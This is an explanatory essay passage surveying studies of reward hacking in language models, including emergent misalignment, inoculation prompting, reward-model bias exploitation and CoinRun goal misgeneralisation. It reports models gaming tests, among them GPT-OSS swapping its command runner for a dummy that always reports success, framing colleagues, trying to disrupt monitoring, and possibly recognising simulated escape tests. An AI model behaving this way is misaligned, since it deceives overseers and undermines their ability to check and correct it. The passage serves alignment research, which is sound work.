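Another set of about 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. Models trained on these documents gave more answers based on consequences once they had learned to hack, whereas learning to hack without the documents made no meaningful difference. A model's earlier training therefore partly determined which disposition came with the rewarded behaviour, much as how a salamander's foot develops affects which toes it can lose.

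### Hackers that behave well elsewhere

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment on four open models. The models were rewarded for hacking and regularly learned to do it, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent and much less than in Anthropic's experiment.

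In one version, the models first read invented documents describing the hacks. The researchers trained each model twice, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. Both sizes of a model called Olmo learned to hack in both runs:

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Tried to disrupt monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% |
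| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% |

Some of these differences may be noise, since the researchers chose by hand which checkpoint of each run to test. But the first run of Olmo 7B framed a colleague far more often than the second, even though both runs used the same rewards and documents.

Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit in this study. The average rate of misbehaviour was even highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack, but in a discussion of the results Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

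In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wider variety of coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on most of the misbehaviour tests from the Anthropic study. The exception was a test about disrupting monitoring, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training.

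Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of permission, telling a model in very strong terms never to hack. They expected that it might become worse in general if training then rewarded it for disobeying. The hacking dipped and then recovered, and nothing else changed. This counts against the simple explanation that any reward for forbidden cheating strengthens a bad character.

The researchers think the models learned a toolkit of tricks rather than a general disposition. Both models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour, so they were capable of it. However, the training that taught them the tricks may have been too weak, or too limited to software, for its effects to spread further.

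These studies used different models, tasks and methods, so we can't tell which difference matters most. They do show that rewarding a model for hacking does not by itself determine its wider disposition. They are the closest thing to experimental support for the argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that several motives can fit the same rewarded behaviour.

#### What permission leaves behind

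Permission to hack during training can also limit when a model hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that hacked nearly 100% of the time when the prompt contained a particular sentence and almost never when the researchers removed it.

A model that behaves well by default may still be able to misbehave. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes an experiment with models that were trained to write insecure code under a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. Without a special prompt, these models behaved well. The prompt "You are evil" brought back the wider misbehaviour, and "You write insecure code" brought back some of it. Someone who tested only the default behaviour would have concluded that the models had never acquired the trait. Anthropic also studied inoculation prompting and found that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

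Developers can instead remove the reward for hacking, which works whatever mechanism would have produced the hacking. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers checked their training tasks beforehand and still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training. One collection had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the correct solution in a project's history. So many fixes suggest that developers often don't know exactly what they are rewarding.

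### One habit with two mechanisms

The same reward can even produce two mechanisms for one habit in a single model. Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examined a model trained on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Developers had then trained it to exploit some of these biases, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The documents also described biases it was never rewarded for exploiting, such as a preference for poems that end with a rhyme about the task.

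A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same short texts when they were not formatted as conversations. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of an extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%, so the model was adding the rhyme through a general mechanism for scoring well, even though training had never rewarded it in this case.

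When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, which came mostly from a direct link between cooking and chocolate. A list of the rewarded behaviours would have included the chocolate but not the rhyme, and would not have shown that the chocolate answer had a second, separate pathway.

### The coin at the end of the level

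An experiment with a simple video game had already shown that a reward need not produce the goal its designers had in mind. In CoinRun, a player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

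Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was what the designers intended, and the agent earned less of it in the new levels. Throughout training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward.

The agent had two parts, one that chose its actions and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases, whereas it should have stopped at the wall if the first part had learned to seek it. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

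Later work has focused on preventing this. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then pursued it wherever it was placed. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that continued to learn in the new levels without further information about reward.

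The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues had a mouse find cheese placed at random within a region at the top right corner of a maze. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### When the training pressure is enough

Knowing what training rewarded is enough to predict a model's behaviour in a new setting if every mechanism that could have earned the reward would act the same way there. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that goes right will both reach it. A developer can predict this without knowing which agent training produced. If the coin is moved, the two agents can act differently, so the developer can no longer predict the agent's behaviour from the reward alone.

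Developers can infer more about a model's mechanism from the training pressure if they include situations in which the likely mechanisms produce different behaviour. For example, if some coins are in the middle of a level, going right no longer earns the full reward. Developers have to think of the alternative mechanism first, which is easy in the coin example but much harder when the mechanisms are a language model's possible motives.

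Training pressure is also a better guide to averages than to single cases. If scoring never penalises errors, we have good reason to expect more guessing over thousands of questions, but not to expect that a model will guess about Karpathy's papers and refuse to answer about Batson's. Predictions also become less reliable as tasks differ more from those used in training. Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked far more than before on some unfamiliar coding tasks. In other new settings, they tried the first trick that came up and then stopped, although looking further would have earned more reward.

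A well-chosen experiment can often settle the remaining cases without inspecting the mechanism. Researchers used a permeable wall to distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall" without examining the part of the network that chose the actions. The other part never chooses actions, so they had to read its estimates directly.

Inspection is most valuable when nobody has thought of a situation that would distinguish two mechanisms, or nobody can safely create one. Developers can't give a model a real opportunity to escape their control to see what it does, and a capable model may recognise a simulated one. Asking the model is a poor substitute for inspection, as Llama's sincere-sounding approval of reward hacking showed. But inspection isn't yet dependable either, and the Anthropic researchers warned that their method would very likely miss important computations relevant to safety.

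### Whether the two answers can conflict

A correct account of a model's training can't contradict a correct account of its mechanism, just as winter starvation and cold air don't compete to explain a warbler's migration. Conflicts arise when someone infers one account from the other. For example, "We rewarded the agent for reaching coins, so it seeks coins" infers a mechanism from the training. The inference proved wrong when the coin was moved and the agent didn't seek it, though it had been rewarded for reaching coins.

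Evidence about the mechanism can also correct a claim about the training. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's training had only favoured guessing, it would be odd for its "can't answer" features to be active by default. The Anthropic researchers attribute the circuit to fine-tuning, in which developers train models to avoid making things up. The pressure to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe was therefore not the only pressure on this model. This doesn't contradict their argument that most tests reward guessing.

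The two explanations can lead to conflicting practical advice even when both are right. Jose and Stastny note that giving permission can speed up reward hacking during training, although it reduces the wider misbehaviour. This gives developers a reason to avoid it if they mainly want programs that work, but a reason to use it if they fear the wider misbehaviour. Closing loopholes serves both purposes, but developers can't close loopholes that nobody has found.
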